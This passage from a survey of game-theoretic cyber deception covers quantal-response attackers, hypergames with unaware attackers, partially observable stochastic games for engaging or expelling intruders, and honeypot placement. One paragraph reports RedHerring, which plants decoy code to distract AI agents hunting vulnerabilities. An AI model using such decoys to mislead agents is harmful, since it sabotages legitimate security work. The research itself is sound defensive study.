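In the main game, however, the quantal plan improved the defender's payoff of about −77 by only 0.03 to 0.49 points, or less than 1%. The much larger gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of tests in which Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs for each configuration. The quantal plan's advantage was also larger in the game with nine tied targets, where the defender got about −80 with the standard plan and −65.5 with a quantal plan with λ at 2.

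In a game with eight machines, the defender did worst against a moderately rational attacker. The defender's best plan gave a payoff of −47.3 when the attacker's rationality parameter λ was 0.1, −51.2 when it was 0.5 and −48.9 against a perfectly rational attacker. This is probably because a moderately rational attacker still finds valuable targets fairly often but is harder to steer than one who always responds to small differences in payoff.

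Rahman and colleagues also tested the plan for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other decision rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, slightly worse against four and about the same against two. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who treated nearly equal targets as equal and then chose the one worst for the defender. It did slightly worse than the standard plan against the attacker closest to a naive one, who assumed that the defender placed decoys at random.

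Rahman and colleagues recommend setting λ to 5 for a defender with no data on past attacks. They note that studies of people in physical security games usually find values between 0.5 and 2. But the effect of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In their game, where a successful attack can be worth up to about 100 points, an attacker with λ at 2 is about 400 times as likely to choose a target as one worth three points less. A value measured in another game may therefore describe a much more or less careful attacker in this one.

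A defender can estimate λ from the targets that attackers have chosen. Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, study attackers who deliberately change their behaviour to mislead a defender who is learning from it. An attacker who expects the defender to adapt could choose poor targets for a while, so that the defender plans for a more careless opponent than it faces.

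## Hypergames with attackers who do not know decoys exist

The naive attacker in the Cyber Deception Game chooses once from a fixed ranking and learns nothing. During a longer intrusion, an attacker who has never thought of decoys may see things it can't explain, and Bayes' rule doesn't predict what the attacker will do next.

### Why a prior of zero never moves

A prior of zero can't rise, because it makes the numerator in Bayes' rule zero, but even a tiny positive prior can rise with enough evidence. In the earlier example, 60% of honeypots and 10% of real machines had suspiciously few files. An attacker with a prior of one in a million would need eight independent signs of that strength to think a honeypot more likely than not.

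If the attacker sees something that no real machine would do, the denominator in Bayes' rule is also zero, so the posterior is undefined.

Assigning decoys a prior probability of zero still assumes that the attacker has thought of them. In a Bayesian game, the standard model of hidden information, each player has a list of the types the other might be and a probability for each. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypergame instead because its attacker has never listed the sensors a defender might be hiding.

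### Hypergame levels

Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 for conflicts in which the players disagree about who is playing, which moves exist or what the outcomes are worth. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, distinguish several levels:

- **Level 0:** both players see the same game.
- **Level 1:** the players see different games, and neither knows it.
- **Level 2:** at least one player knows that the other sees a different game, and can plan around the mistake.
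- **Level 3:** a player also reasons about what the other thinks it believes. An attacker might know about the decoys and know that the defender thinks it doesn't.

Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is an option. That player should always choose paper, which can't lose to rock or paper. At level 1, the opponent doesn't know about the mistake and chooses each option a third of the time, so it wins a third of the rounds. At level 2, the opponent knows about the mistake, so it chooses scissors and wins every round.

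Most hypergames about decoys are level 2. The defender knows both the true game and the attacker's mistaken version of it, while the attacker thinks its version is the only one.

### Placing decoys on the attacker's map

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) models an intrusion as a graph. Each point in the graph is a possible state of the intrusion, and in each state either the attacker or the defender chooses the next move. The attacker wins by reaching a target state.

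The defender can place two kinds of decoy. A trap looks like an ordinary step on the way to a target, such as a patched vulnerability that still appears open. A fake target looks like a goal, such as a honeypot that imitates a data server. Both are dead ends, but the attacker doesn't know this.

The attacker works out where it can win as follows:

1. It starts with the targets on its map, including any fake ones, and gives them rank 0.
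2. It adds each of its own states that has at least one move into this set, and each defender state whose moves all lead into it. These have rank 1.
3. It repeats the second step, raising the rank by one each time, until there is nothing left to add.

The result is the attacker's winning region. The rank is the number of moves within which the attacker can force the game to reach a target, and a greedy attacker always makes a move that lowers the rank.

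The defender then does a similar calculation in reverse, starting with the set of decoys. It adds each of its own states that has at least one move into the set, and each attacker state where every move the attacker would consider rational leads into the set. From any state in the final set, the defender can steer the attacker into a decoy.

Kulkarni and colleagues also require each defender move to look rational on the attacker's map, so that the attacker doesn't become suspicious before it reaches a decoy. In their model, this requirement doesn't leave the defender worse off. Wherever the attacker expects to win, it expects every defender move to fail, so no move looks less rational than another. A real attacker might well become suspicious if nobody was protecting the database.

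Their main example has 12 states, two of them targets, and the defender makes state 7 a fake target. The table shows who wins from four of the other states:

| State | Who moves | No decoy | Decoy, informed attacker | Decoy, unaware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | defender | attacker | defender | defender |
| 8 | attacker | attacker | defender | defender |
| 5 | attacker | attacker | attacker | defender |
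| 2 | attacker | attacker | attacker | attacker |

From state 5, the attacker can go to state 2 and then to a real target, or go straight to the fake one. The fake target looks closer, so a greedy attacker chooses it. An informed attacker would choose state 2 and win. At states 8 and 9, the attacker's ignorance makes no difference because the decoy blocks the way to the real targets.

Kulkarni and colleagues measure the "value of deception" as the share of non-target states in the attacker's original winning region that become winning for the defender. This measure counts states 8 and 9 as well as state 5, so it overstates how much the defender gains from the attacker's ignorance.

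### Choosing where to put them

Kulkarni and colleagues place decoys one at a time to avoid testing every combination. Each decoy goes where it adds the most states to the defender's winning region. They place the fake targets first because, against a greedy attacker, a fake target protects at least as many states as a trap in the same place.

This method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result if no two decoys together protect a state that neither protects alone. Kulkarni and colleagues give a second condition for the same guarantee, but that condition holds only if each decoy protects only its own position.

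They test the method on a seven-by-seven grid where a cat protects two pieces of cheese from a mouse. To place two traps, the method checks 85 placements instead of all 903 pairs. The first trap goes next to a piece of cheese and gives a value of deception of 0.28, and the second raises it to 0.5. Traps work best close to the real cheese, where they cut off the mouse's routes, while fake cheese can work well further away because it attracts the mouse.

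A decoy can be worth much more as a fake target than as a trap. In one random graph with 150 states, a decoy at state 22 had a value of 0.75 as a fake target but only 0.42 as a trap. Placing decoys one at a time can also miss the best pair. In the same graph, state 22 was the best first choice, but the best pair that included it reached only 0.79, while a pair without it reached 0.81.

An attacker is harder to lure if it randomises among all the moves that keep it in its winning region, because it may then ignore a fake target even when that target looks closest. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that fake targets and traps protect the same states against this attacker, and that decoys never protect more states against it than against a greedy one.

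### When the attacker sees something its map rules out

Kulkarni and colleagues end the game when the attacker reaches a decoy, so they don't model what an attacker would do after discovering the deception. Udupa and colleagues do model this, but with a hidden sensor instead of a decoy. Their defender moves through a network or grid towards a goal and uses sensors to work out its own position. The attacker can jam sensors, but doesn't know about the hidden one until the defender uses it.

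The attacker can discover its mistake in two ways. If the defender makes a move that seems irrational according to the attacker's map, the attacker learns that its map is wrong but not how. If the defender uses the hidden sensor, the attacker learns what was missing. Udupa and colleagues prove that a defender who wants to be certain of reaching its goal gains nothing from making an irrational-looking move without also using the sensor.

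After the discovery, the attacker needs time before it can jam the new sensor, for example to install equipment nearby. Udupa and colleagues solve this later stage first, finding the situations from which the defender is sure to win despite the attacker's new knowledge. They then solve the earlier stage, in which the attacker still uses the wrong map and the defender tries to reveal the sensor in one of those situations.

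In a network with 25 nodes, for example, one move from node 5 leads to either node 4 or node 10, and the defender must act differently at each. None of the visible sensors can tell these two nodes apart, but the hidden sensor can if the attacker needs at least one step to react.

The table shows the number of starting positions from which the defender is sure to win. The percentages are the value of deception, defined here as the share of possible but uncertain wins that the hidden sensors make certain.

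| Attacker's delay | Network with 25 nodes | Six-by-six grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 9 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| 1 step | 12 (25%) | 8 (10.5%) |
| 2 steps | 12 (25%) | 12 (31.5%) |
| 3 steps | 15 (50%) | 14 (42.1%) |

If the attacker can react immediately, secrecy is worthless in both examples. The defender benefits only from the time the attacker needs to adapt.

The same may be true of many decoys, but discovery is simpler in this model than in practice. The attacker understands the whole game as soon as it sees a hidden sensor, and in the grid example, revealing one sensor also exposes the other. On a real network, an intruder who recognises a honeypot learns that there are decoys but not where the others are.

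An attacker may also touch a decoy without realising it. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) includes states in which only the defender knows that this has happened. *Deceptive Labeling* (2020) suggests that the defender could try to keep the attacker away from the decoys if touching one would reveal what it is. That could make sense if the decoys are mainly meant to influence the attacker's route.

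### Hypergame expected utility

Other hypergame models give the players numerical payoffs and let them doubt their own view of the game. They use hypergame expected utility, which a player calculates as

(1 − g) × average payoff against the strategies it expects + g × payoff against the opponent's most harmful strategy.

Here g is between 0 and 1 and measures the player's uncertainty about its own view. A player with g = 0 trusts its beliefs completely, and one with g = 1 plans for the worst case.

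In Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, the attacker gains 15 from attacking a real system and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. If it believes the share of honeypots, p, is 10%, its expected payoff from attacking is 11.3. If it allows for uncertainty by giving weight g to the worst outcome, the loss of 22, the expected payoff falls to 11.3(1 − g) − 22g, which is negative once g is above about 34%. In a choice this simple, the attacker acts as if the share of honeypots were p + g(1 − p) instead of p. Even an attacker that believes there are no honeypots (p = 0) would withdraw if g were above 41%.

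A vague unease can make the attacker cautious even without a specific belief in honeypots, which seems to solve the problem of the zero prior. But someone still has to include the honeypot among the possible worst cases.

*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that used hypergames to plan honeypot defences. One considered when to use low-interaction honeypots, which imitate only a few services, and when to use high-interaction ones, which behave more like complete systems.

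In their own model, the defender has 15 mission drones that survey an area and five honey drones that attract attacks by sending stronger signals. The attacker tries to overload up to five drones per round and chooses them by signal strength. Each player has ten strategies, which correspond to different signal levels.

The attacker doesn't know which drones are decoys, but it is far from unaware. Its uncertainty is

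g = exp(−λ × d × n),

where λ is a constant, d is its ability to detect deception and n is the number of its successful attacks. Since n starts at zero, g starts at 1. The attacker is therefore as cautious as possible at first and grows more confident as it succeeds, whereas an attacker who had never thought of decoys would be confident from the start.

Wan and colleagues also change the worst-case part of the formula, multiplying the worst payoff by the number of strategies and by the probability the player assigns to the opponent using the strategy that produces it. This makes no difference if all strategies seem equally likely. But the players estimate these probabilities from how often they have seen each strategy, so a strategy they have never seen gets a weight of zero, and the original problem returns.

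### Combining hypergames with reinforcement learning

A defender trained by deep reinforcement learning normally begins by trying actions at random, which could ruin a short mission. Wan and colleagues first let an agent choose actions by hypergame expected utility and record how often it picks each one. They use these frequencies to weight the output of a neural network, which then learns from experience.

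They ran 100 simulations of each scenario and compared the combined method with several alternatives:

- no defence;
- an intrusion detection system;
- ContainerDrone, which limits the computing resources that an attack can use up;
- honey drones with a fixed signal strength;
- honey drones controlled by hypergame expected utility alone or by reinforcement learning alone.

The combined method completed up to twice as much of the mission as the defences without honey drones. It completed over 95% of the mission against an attacker with a fixed strategy. ContainerDrone used the most energy because it kept drones in the air after they had stopped doing useful work.

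The factor of two includes the effect of having honey drones at all, so it doesn't measure how much the hypergame helps. Even honey drones with a fixed signal did well. Comparing the different ways of controlling them is a better test. After about 60 rounds of training, the combined method kept at least as many drones active and connected as reinforcement learning alone, which did at least as well as hypergame expected utility alone.

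Attackers that used hypergame expected utility did more damage than the others. Allowing the attacker more targets also reduced mission completion, but only up to about five targets per round. Beyond that, probably few other drones had a signal strong enough for the attacker to target them. Wan and colleagues haven't tested the method on physical drones, and they acknowledge that a real defender may not know how uncertain its attacker is.

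### If the attacker learns about the decoys

The main objection to relying on the attacker's unawareness is that it can end suddenly, because an insider, a leak or a single clumsy honeypot could reveal the deception. In one example from *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, an attacker who knows that node 2 is a decoy goes to node 3 instead. State 5 in Kulkarni and colleagues' example is vulnerable in the same way.

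The objection is weaker for decoys that don't depend entirely on the attacker's ignorance. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) models players who sometimes receive a decoy signal instead of a true one and can't tell which. Against an opponent who expects this, decoys can at best reduce the opponent's chance of winning to one half, which is still useful if the opponent would otherwise be well informed.

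*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tests RedHerring, which plants decoys in software code to distract AI agents that are looking for vulnerabilities. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities an agent confirmed by 37.2%, even though a notice had warned it that the code might contain decoys. The comparison was with an agent that received the same warning about code without decoys. Warned agents spent less effort on decoys, but the decoys still took up about 30% of the text they generated.

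A defender can prepare for disclosure by planning for an attacker who already knows decoys exist. In the graph model, the defender then relies only on states such as 8 and 9, where the decoy blocks even an informed attacker. This guarantee holds even if the information leaks, but the defender gives up the chance to exploit an unaware attacker at state 5.

Kouam and Rass consider an intermediate case, in which the defender can't fully hide its intrusion detectors and doesn't know exactly what the attacker believes about them. The attacker learns from how often it has seen each deployment, so the defender can influence the attacker's beliefs by choosing which deployments to reveal. They find that this recovers some of what the defender loses when the attacker can observe its defences.

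Another reply is to replace the zero prior with a small positive one, so that Bayes' rule can raise it. The prior should apply to the network as a whole. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a network of 100 machines uses decoys, and that if it does, 20 of the machines are honeypots. The attacker's prior for any one machine is then 0.2%. Finding suspiciously few files on one machine raises this to only 1.2%, so the attacker attacks every machine.

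Once the attacker recognises one honeypot for certain, it knows that the network uses decoys. Its estimate of the probability that any other machine is a honeypot rises to 19/99, or 19%, and to 59% for a machine with few files. With a 50% threshold, it now avoids machines with few files. If it had given each machine an independent 0.2% chance of being a honeypot, finding one would not have changed its estimates for the others.

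This approach keeps the defender's early advantage and predicts when it will end, which planning for an informed attacker doesn't. But the prediction depends on numbers the modeller has to invent. If the attacker initially gives a 1% chance that the network uses decoys, and the first seven machines it looks at all have suspiciously few files, it will think the network probably uses them. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes eleven such machines in a row. The attacker also needs some idea of what decoys look like and how many there might be, which someone who had never thought of them would not have.

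*Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) treats unawareness as missing information in a game with many stages. Only the defender knows which deception technique is active. If the attacker has a list of the possible techniques and a probability for each, its unawareness becomes ordinary uncertainty, and the modeller can solve the game by tracking how the attacker's beliefs change.

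## Partially observable stochastic games for attacks that unfold over time

During a long intrusion, the attacker can update its beliefs many times, and the defender can try to influence each update. Horák's *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* describes a model of this, first published with Zhu and Bošanský in 2017. The attacker moves through a network without knowing whether the defender has detected it. After detecting the attacker, the defender can expel it or let it stay and feed it false data. The data the attacker steals are therefore real before detection and decoys afterwards.

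The intruder initially assigns zero probability to having been detected. This probability can rise as it acts, because each action may trigger an alarm and the intruder knows how likely that is.

### Engaging or expelling an intruder

The network has three layers: public services, confidential data and physical equipment. The attacker starts outside and always knows which layer it has reached. In each step it can wait or do one of three things:

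- compromise a machine in the next layer, with a 20% chance that the defender detects it;
- steal data quietly, with a 10% chance of detection;
- take a system down, which does immediate damage but forces the attacker to leave and start again.

A defender who has detected the attacker can engage it or block it, and both sides move at the same time. Blocking sends the attacker back outside. The game is zero-sum, with these losses for the defender in layer i:

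| Attacker's action | Not detected | Detected and engaged | Detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Steal data | 15i | −2 | 0 |
| Take down | 25i | 25i | 0 |

A negative loss means the defender gains by learning about the attacker's methods. Each step counts for 5% less than the one before. Horák and his co-authors chose the payoffs and detection rates after talking to an expert rather than estimating them from data.

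The attacker notices when the defender blocks it, but it can't tell real data from false data. An intruder who could check a stolen file against another source would learn much faster.

### One step of belief updating

Let q be the attacker's probability that the defender has already detected it, e the probability that the defender engages a detected attacker, and d the chance of detection in this step. If the attacker acts and the defender doesn't expel it, the new probability is

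q′ = (qe + (1 − q)d) / (qe + 1 − q).

Suppose q is 30%, e is 80% and the attacker steals data, so d is 10%. Out of 1,000 intruders, the defender has detected 300 and expels 60 of those. It also detects 70 of the other 700 during the theft. The defender has now detected 310 of the 940 intruders still inside, so q rises to 33%.

If the defender always blocked, q would fall to 10%, because an intruder who is still inside could only have been detected in the latest step. If the defender always engaged, q would rise to 37% and keep rising with every theft.

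If e stays constant, repeated theft takes q to d/(1 − e), which is 50% in this example. The defender can therefore hold the attacker's belief at a chosen level by expelling detected intruders at the right rate.

### The best time to expel the intruder

The defender's expected loss is 282.154 under the optimal strategy and 429.375 if it always blocks. An attacker that expects to be blocked goes straight to Layer 3 and steals data until the defender expels it. This attacker never estimates the chance that it has been detected at more than 20%.

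Horák gives no figure for always engaging, but the payoffs imply a loss of about 325. The attacker's best reply is to reach Layer 3, steal data twice, take a system down and start again. Always engaging is better than always blocking but worse than mixing the two.

Under the optimal strategy, the attacker's belief settles at 49.68%. To keep it there during repeated theft, the defender has to engage a detected attacker about 80% of the time. At that belief, stealing data and taking a system down in Layer 3 have the same expected value to the attacker, about 336. The value of taking a system down is 67.5 for the damage plus 268 for the chance to start again. Above 49.68%, the attacker would rather do the damage at once, so the defender holds the belief at that level to keep the attacker stealing data.

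The defender engages more often in the deeper layers, where the attacker has more to gain from real data and tolerates more suspicion. On average, 4.577 steps pass between detection and expulsion. Horák suggests that a defender could use this time to check whether an alert was false and avoid blocking a legitimate user. But the model has no legitimate users, so the figure of 282 doesn't include that benefit.

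The optimal strategy assumes an attacker who reasons about deception. An attacker who never suspects deception would steal from Layer 3 indefinitely, and a defender who always engages would then lose about 101, compared with 282 under the optimal strategy. Always engaging has the lower expected loss unless the probability that the attacker is suspicious is above about 81%.

The defender in this model can start deceiving the attacker as soon as the attacker is detected. *When to Deceive* (2025) also lets the defender decide when to start.

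### The one-sided game

This is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, a game over many steps in which one player sees the full state and the other holds only a belief about it. In the notation of Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, it consists of:

- a set of states S;
- sets of actions A₁ and A₂ for the two players;
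- a set O of observations that player 1 can receive;
- the probability T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that player 1 observes o and the game moves from state s to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂) for player 1, which player 2 loses;
- an initial belief b₀ and a discount factor γ.

Player 1 is the uncertain player, here the attacker. Player 2 sees the state and everything player 1 has done and observed. If player 2 chooses action a₂ in state s with probability π₂(a₂ | s), player 1's new belief is

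b′(s′) = Σ b(s) π₂(a₂ | s) T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂) / Pr(o),

where the sum is over s and a₂, and Pr(o) is the total of the numerators over all s′. The formula for q′ is a special case.

The defender can have full information in this model even though it misses some intrusions, because it has no move until it detects one. Horák assumes that after detection the defender can reconstruct what the attacker did from the traces.

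One-sided information makes the game much easier to solve because player 2 can compute player 1's belief exactly. If both players had private information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Horák notes that one early method for general games could handle only about four steps of a trivially small game.

### Narrowing the gap between two bounds

The solution method works with the value function V*(b), the most that player 1 can expect to get from belief b onwards. It satisfies

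V*(b) = min over π₂, max over π₁, of [expected R + γ Σ Pr(a₁, o) V*(b′)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies for the current step and the sum is over player 1's actions and observations.

The value function is convex. Suppose player 1 fixes a plan. Player 2 knows the state and can choose the best reply in each one, so the plan guarantees player 1 a fixed payoff in each state. At belief b, the plan guarantees the average of these payoffs weighted by b, which is linear in b. The value function is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, so it is convex.

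For example, an attacker in Layer 3 could plan to take a system down immediately. This guarantees 343 if the defender hasn't detected the attacker, but only 268 if it has, because the defender would then block the attack. The line for this plan is therefore 343 − 75q. At the settled belief, the plan gives about 306, less than the 336 the attacker gets by making the timing of its attack unpredictable.

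Heuristic search value iteration keeps a lower and an upper bound on V* and narrows the gap between them:

1. The lower bound starts as player 1's guaranteed payoff from acting at random. The upper bound starts as its payoff if it could see the state.
2. At the initial belief, the algorithm uses a linear program to solve the current step, with the lower bound standing in for future values. This gives a strategy for player 2.
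3. It computes the belief that would follow each action and observation, and moves to the one where the gap exceeds the permitted error by the most.
4. At each belief it visits, it adds a new linear function to the lower bound and a new point to the upper bound. The upper bound elsewhere comes from connecting such points.
5. When the gap is small enough, it goes back through the beliefs it visited, updates the bounds again and starts another search from the initial belief.

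The algorithm stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most ε. The permitted error after t steps is ε/γᵗ, because discounting makes later errors matter less. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, it is about 2.8 after 20 steps. The algorithm therefore spends little time on beliefs that the players are unlikely to reach or that come very late. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving zero-sum one-sided partially observable stochastic games* that the algorithm converges and that the final bounds give both players near-optimal strategies.

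In Horák's tests, a game with two pursuers chasing an evader took 9 seconds to solve on a three-by-three grid and 3.5 hours on a three-by-six grid. But a game with fewer states can take longer to solve. A patrol game with 4,656 states took 27 minutes, while a version with 964 states and one fewer guard took 3.5 hours because the guards were harder to coordinate.

### Why large networks need a compact belief

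The engage-or-block game has few states because it only tracks the attacker's layer and whether the defender has detected the attacker. If the attacker can hold any combination of machines, the number of states roughly doubles with each extra machine. In the network in Horák and Bošanský's 2019 paper, the attacker always holds the entry machine and wins by reaching a target, so n machines give 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states. That is 513 states for 11 machines and 32,769 for 17. A belief assigns a probability to each state, and the linear program also has to cover every attack path from each of them.

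The compact representation stores only the probability that the attacker holds each machine. A belief about 17 machines then takes 17 numbers instead of 32,769, but it loses the correlations between machines. For example, if the attacker has a 50% chance of holding each of two machines, the representation can't distinguish the case where the attacker holds both or neither from the case where the attacker always holds exactly one.

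The algorithm fills this gap with whichever combination is worst for the uncertain player, so the resulting value can be too low for that player but never too high. Horák and colleagues also rewrite the linear program so it never lists the full set of states.

On small networks the exact method was competitive with the compact one and sometimes faster. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, it ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks. The compact method solved networks of 17 machines with less than 1 GB. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, which were small enough to check against the exact method, the compact solution was at most about 1% worse than the optimum. This is weak evidence about larger networks, where the connections between infections might matter more.

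*The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the engage-or-block game differently, by giving the attacker a fixed number of memory states so it can't track its exact belief. This simplification makes it possible to handle more layers, but the defender's strategy is only guaranteed to work against attackers with limited memory. The paper's formal definition swaps the roles by giving the infiltrator full information, which contradicts the abstract and the example.

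### When the defender is the one learning

In the 17-machine networks, the defender is the uncertain player. The attacker knows which machines it holds and chooses a path to the target. The defender places a honeypot on one connection and learns only whether the attacker touched it. Crossing the connection from machine 3 to machine 5, for example, lowers the attacker's payoff by 2, or by 10 if the honeypot is there. After hitting a honeypot, the attacker can change its path and the defender can move the honeypot.

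Here the attacker influences what the defender believes. The attacker may avoid the easiest path because taking it would reveal too much about which machines it controls. In the engage-or-block game, the defender also influences what the attacker believes when it could block but chooses not to.

In the game where the defender is uncertain, assuming that the attacker has full information is cautious, and the resulting strategy still works if secrets leak to the attacker. The game where the attacker is uncertain favours the defender, because it assumes the defender knows exactly what a detected intruder has done. A defender who misjudged the intruder's layer might engage the intruder just before it took down a physical device.

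In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Park and Dagher (2025) model a defender who uses honeypots and intrusion alerts to learn an attacker's type, meaning its skill and target. In their case study, low-skill attackers have four exploits, medium-skill attackers six and high-skill attackers eight. If an attacker uses an exploit that low-skill attackers lack, the defender can rule out low skill. If it uses one that only high-skill attackers have, the defender knows it is high-skill.

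After each round, the defender updates its beliefs and uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose new honeypot positions. In seven scenarios with two attackers each, no attacker succeeded after the second round. The method also ran on networks with 500 nodes. But with only one honeypot, it sometimes did worse than random placement. Park and Dagher attribute this to the uniform prior in the first round.

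The modeled attackers always choose the working exploit that takes the least effort, and never spend extra effort to hide their type. A skilled attacker could use basic exploits until it was close to the target, so the defender would prepare for the wrong type of attacker. The one-sided game allows for this deception, but exact solutions are only practical for much smaller networks.

### When both sides are uncertain

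Huang and Zhu model two-sided uncertainty with multistage Bayesian games. The defender doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or an attacker, and the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is sophisticated or primitive. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) treats honeypots as one source of the attacker's uncertainty.

In *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019), the defender's payoff rises in steps as the defender becomes more certain that it is facing an attacker. The defender changes its policy only when its belief crosses a threshold, so an attacker gains nothing from lowering the defender's suspicion unless this moves the belief across a threshold.

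A primitive defender can also pretend to be sophisticated. The attacker does worse when neither side knows the other's type than when only the defender is uncertain. But the defender still does worse than it would if both sides knew each other's type, so the defender gains more from identifying the attacker than from confusing it.

Zhang and colleagues explain how to solve such games, which requires finding beliefs and strategies together, as in the signalling games. To make this manageable over many stages, they use conjugate priors, which keep the same form after an update. A defender might start with the equivalent of one suspicious action in ten. After seeing three more in five further actions, it would have four in fifteen, and its estimate of the share of suspicious actions would rise from 10% to 27%. The algorithm can include these counts in the state of the game and work backwards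 from the last stage.

A player's type stays fixed in these games, so evidence about it accumulates. In the engage-or-block game, the hidden fact can change at every step, so the attacker's belief can stay near 50% indefinitely. A fixed hidden fact can make a long game much simpler. For example, a single linear program is enough to solve the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game.

Horák also extends heuristic search to games in which neither player sees the full state but all observations are public, so each player can still compute the other's belief. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for finding near-optimal solutions even when both players have private observations.

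### Computing honeypot positions in 2026

Faster approximations now exist for one-sided games. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) computes values for a limited set of beliefs and estimates the rest by interpolation. The method matches heuristic search on small games, reaches a near-optimal solution up to 79% faster and can handle larger games.

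Other work re-solves a simpler game whenever the network changes. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies mobile networks in which machines keep leaving. After each departure, the defender needs new probabilities for where to put its honeypots, and the attacker chooses a path to a target. A linear program gives the equilibrium, but it grows quickly with the number of honeypots. With 50 possible positions, going from one honeypot to three increases the number of possible placements from 50 to 19,600.

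Sayed and colleagues tested whether language models could give the answer directly. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on 1,047 solved games and evaluated them on 1,524 others, with networks of 8 to 25 machines and one honeypot. They scored each answer by its exploitability gap, which is how much worse the defender does than in equilibrium when the attacker plays its best reply.

| Method | Gap | Gap if the departed machine was on an attack path | Gap if it was not | Valid answers | Seconds per answer |
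|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 9 | 7 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 91 | 72% | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 128 | 72% | 2.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 480 | 451 | 497 | 100% | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511 | 531 | 499 | 57% | 1.3 |

The best fine-tuned model, Mistral-7B, closed a little over half of the gap between equal probabilities and the linear program. The defender's payoff averaged about −364 at equilibrium, compared with −581 using Mistral's answers. Without fine-tuning, none of the models did better than equal probabilities. These included four proprietary models, but only from their makers' low-cost ranges.

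Even the fine-tuned models did badly when the departed machine had been on an attack path, so that its departure changed the attacker's options. In those cases, only Mistral did better than equal probabilities, and not by much. The gaps were much smaller in the other cases, and Sayed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models which departures matter. But they split the data by departure rather than by network, so the same network could appear in both training and testing. If the departed machine wasn't on any attack path, the solution would barely change, and the model might have memorized it during training.

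The gaps are also uncertain because many answers weren't valid probability distributions. Mistral's were invalid 28% of the time, and Sayed and colleagues scored answers without correcting them.

The models were also at least ten times slower than the linear program they were meant to replace. Sayed and colleagues argue that the models would become the faster option with more honeypots, because the linear program would grow much faster than a description of the network. But their speed estimate assumes that the model's input is only that description and that its output lists only the positions it would use. In the experiments, the input also included the possible moves and payoffs, and the output had to give a probability for every position, so both would grow with the number of honeypots too.

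## The Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, with one real asset among several candidates

Pan, Guan and colleagues introduced the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game in April 2026 in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*. It models an attack with many steps on several candidate sites, of which one is real and the rest are decoys. Only the defender knows which site is real, and this doesn't change during the game. The attacker crosses a map towards the sites and watches where the defender puts its resources. Putting resources on the real site protects it but also gives it away, so the defender can mislead the attacker by putting some on decoys, where they protect nothing.

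### Earlier work on allocation as a signal

Researchers on terrorism had already studied this dilemma. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who alone knows how vulnerable a site is. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness and make an attack more likely. Powell finds that if extra spending is no more effective at weak sites than at strong ones, the defender generally pools, spending the same amount however vulnerable the site is. If it is more effective at weak sites, the defender may do better to spend more on the weak site despite the risk of exposing it.

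Visible defences can also steer an attacker without revealing a secret. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) models a defender who doesn't know which location the attacker prefers. Protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely, so the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended.

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010), the defender can make announcements too. In each period, the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and lasting investments. It then announces its choice truthfully, lies about it or says nothing.

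In one example, 90% of defenders are weak and 10% are strong. An attack costs the attacker 6 and gains it 20 if it succeeds. It succeeds a third of the time against a weak defender and a fifth of the time against a strong one. Strong defenders always stay silent, and so do a third of the weak ones. Out of 100 defenders, 30 weak and 10 strong ones are therefore silent, so the attacker's posterior probability that a silent defender is weak is 75%. An attack on a silent defender succeeds 30% of the time, so the expected gain is 6, which equals the cost.

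The attacker attacks silent defenders 85% of the time. This makes a weak defender indifferent between silence and honesty in the first period, but Zhuang and colleagues seem to have left out the second period. In their own results, a silent defender who survives the first attack is not attacked again, so weak defenders would do better to stay silent every time.

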